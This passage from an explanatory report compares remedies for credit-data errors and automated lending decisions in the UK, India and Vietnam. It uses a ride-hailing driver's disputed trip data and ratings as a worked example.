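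Suppose a lender corrects 1,000 records 30 days late. If everyone affected receives the Indian payment, the lender and the bureau owe about $30,000 between them. If the only penalty is a lawsuit, and one of the 1,000 people sues and wins $10,000 in damages and legal fees, the delay costs a third as much. But if only one person in ten receives the Indian payment, the total falls to $3,000 and the lawsuit is the stronger deterrent. These figures are invented, but they show that the effect of India's rule depends on how reliably companies pay. The rules set only the amount, so measuring their effect would require the RBI to publish the number of payments and compare correction times before and after April 2024.

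The two remedies also give companies different incentives. India's penalty is for delay, so a lender can presumably avoid it by rejecting a complaint on day 20 without looking at the evidence, although the duty to give reasons makes this harder. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company more reason to investigate carefully, at least when a lot of money is at stake. Damages can also cover a large loss, such as the $2,360 in extra interest on the driver's car loan, which would take years to recover at a dollar a day. A fixed penalty is thus likely to do more to speed up ordinary corrections, while a right to sue does more for people with expensive errors and good evidence.

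### Consent to credit scoring in Vietnam

Vietnam's *Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, together with a government decree that sets out the details. It is the country's first full law on the subject and replaced a 2023 decree. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime* (2026) describes the law as still centred on consent.

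Article 27 applies this approach to lending. Mondaq's *Vietnam's Long-Awaited Personal Data Protection Law* explains that financial companies need people's consent to use their credit information to score or rate them or assess their creditworthiness. Lenders must also protect this information as sensitive data and tell people about breaches, according to Chambers' *Landmark Personal Data Protection Law in Vietnam*.

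Consent protects people from scoring they don't know about, but it protects someone who needs a loan much less, because a lender can refuse an applicant it isn't allowed to assess. A driver who agreed to scoring can withdraw consent after a refusal, but this stops further use of the data and does not reopen the application.

The law also covers artificial intelligence and other data-heavy technology in Article 30. Conventus Law summarises the article as requiring such systems to comply with the law, meet ethical standards and have built-in security controls. These duties fall on the companies that run the systems. Unlike the UK and EU rules, they don't give a refused applicant a right to have a person review the decision.

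#### What a driver refused over trip data could do

Suppose a Vietnamese bank refuses the driver a loan because of trip records from a ride-hailing company, the kind of data VPBank used in its models. Article 27 may not apply, because it's unclear whether a list of trips and fares counts as "credit information". Even then, the bank and the ride-hailing company would normally need the driver's consent under the law's general rules, so the driver can start by checking what they agreed to in the loan application and the app's terms.

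Article 4 of the law gives people the right to see their data, have it corrected, request a copy, object to its use, complain and claim damages. These rights cover more than credit files, so the driver could ask both companies for the trips, earnings and ratings they hold. US law doesn't guarantee as much when a lender gets such data directly from a platform. If a month of trips is missing, the driver can use payment records to prove it.

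A disputed passenger rating is a harder case because it is partly an opinion. The law's right to correction is general, and the table shows how it would probably apply.

| What the driver says about a one-star rating | Could the driver have it corrected? |
|---|---|
| The passenger gave five stars, but the app recorded one | Yes, because the record is false |
| The rating was for another driver | Yes, for the same reason |
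| The rating is genuine, but the app worked out the average wrongly | Probably, because the average is false |
| The passenger was angry about traffic | Probably not, because the record correctly shows what the passenger gave |

One rating can matter to a driver who has few. A driver with 48 five-star ratings and two one-star ratings has an average of 4.84. If one of the low ratings should have been five stars, the correct average is 4.92, and a bank that required 4.9 would have refused the driver because of a single false record. If the passenger was just unfair, the driver can ask the ride-hailing company to disregard the rating under its own policies, or explain it to the bank, but neither the company nor the bank has to agree.

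The strict approach to consent worried some lenders while the law was being drafted. Lao Dong's *Completing the legal aspects of personal data, avoiding credit risks* reports that Techcombank, a Vietnamese bank, asked for clear guidance on a proposed ban on selling credit information or passing it illegally between institutions. The bank feared that the ban would disrupt Vietnam's two credit bureaus, one run by the central bank and one private, and therefore the checks lenders make before granting a loan.

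### The three countries compared

| | United Kingdom | India | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Free statutory report from each bureau, and a copy of data held elsewhere | One free full report a year from each bureau, and alerts when a lender reads the file | A right to see personal data, including a platform work record |
| Reasons | Information about significant automated decisions | Reasons for rejecting a correction | No right to reasons for a refusal in Article 4 |
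| Correction | Reply within 28 days, then a notice of up to 200 words | Within 30 days, of which the lender has 21 | A general right to correction |
| Human review | Yes, for significant automated decisions | None in the credit reporting rules | None in Article 4 |
| Compensation | A court claim for harm from a breach of data protection law | ₹100 a day after 30 days | A claim for damages |
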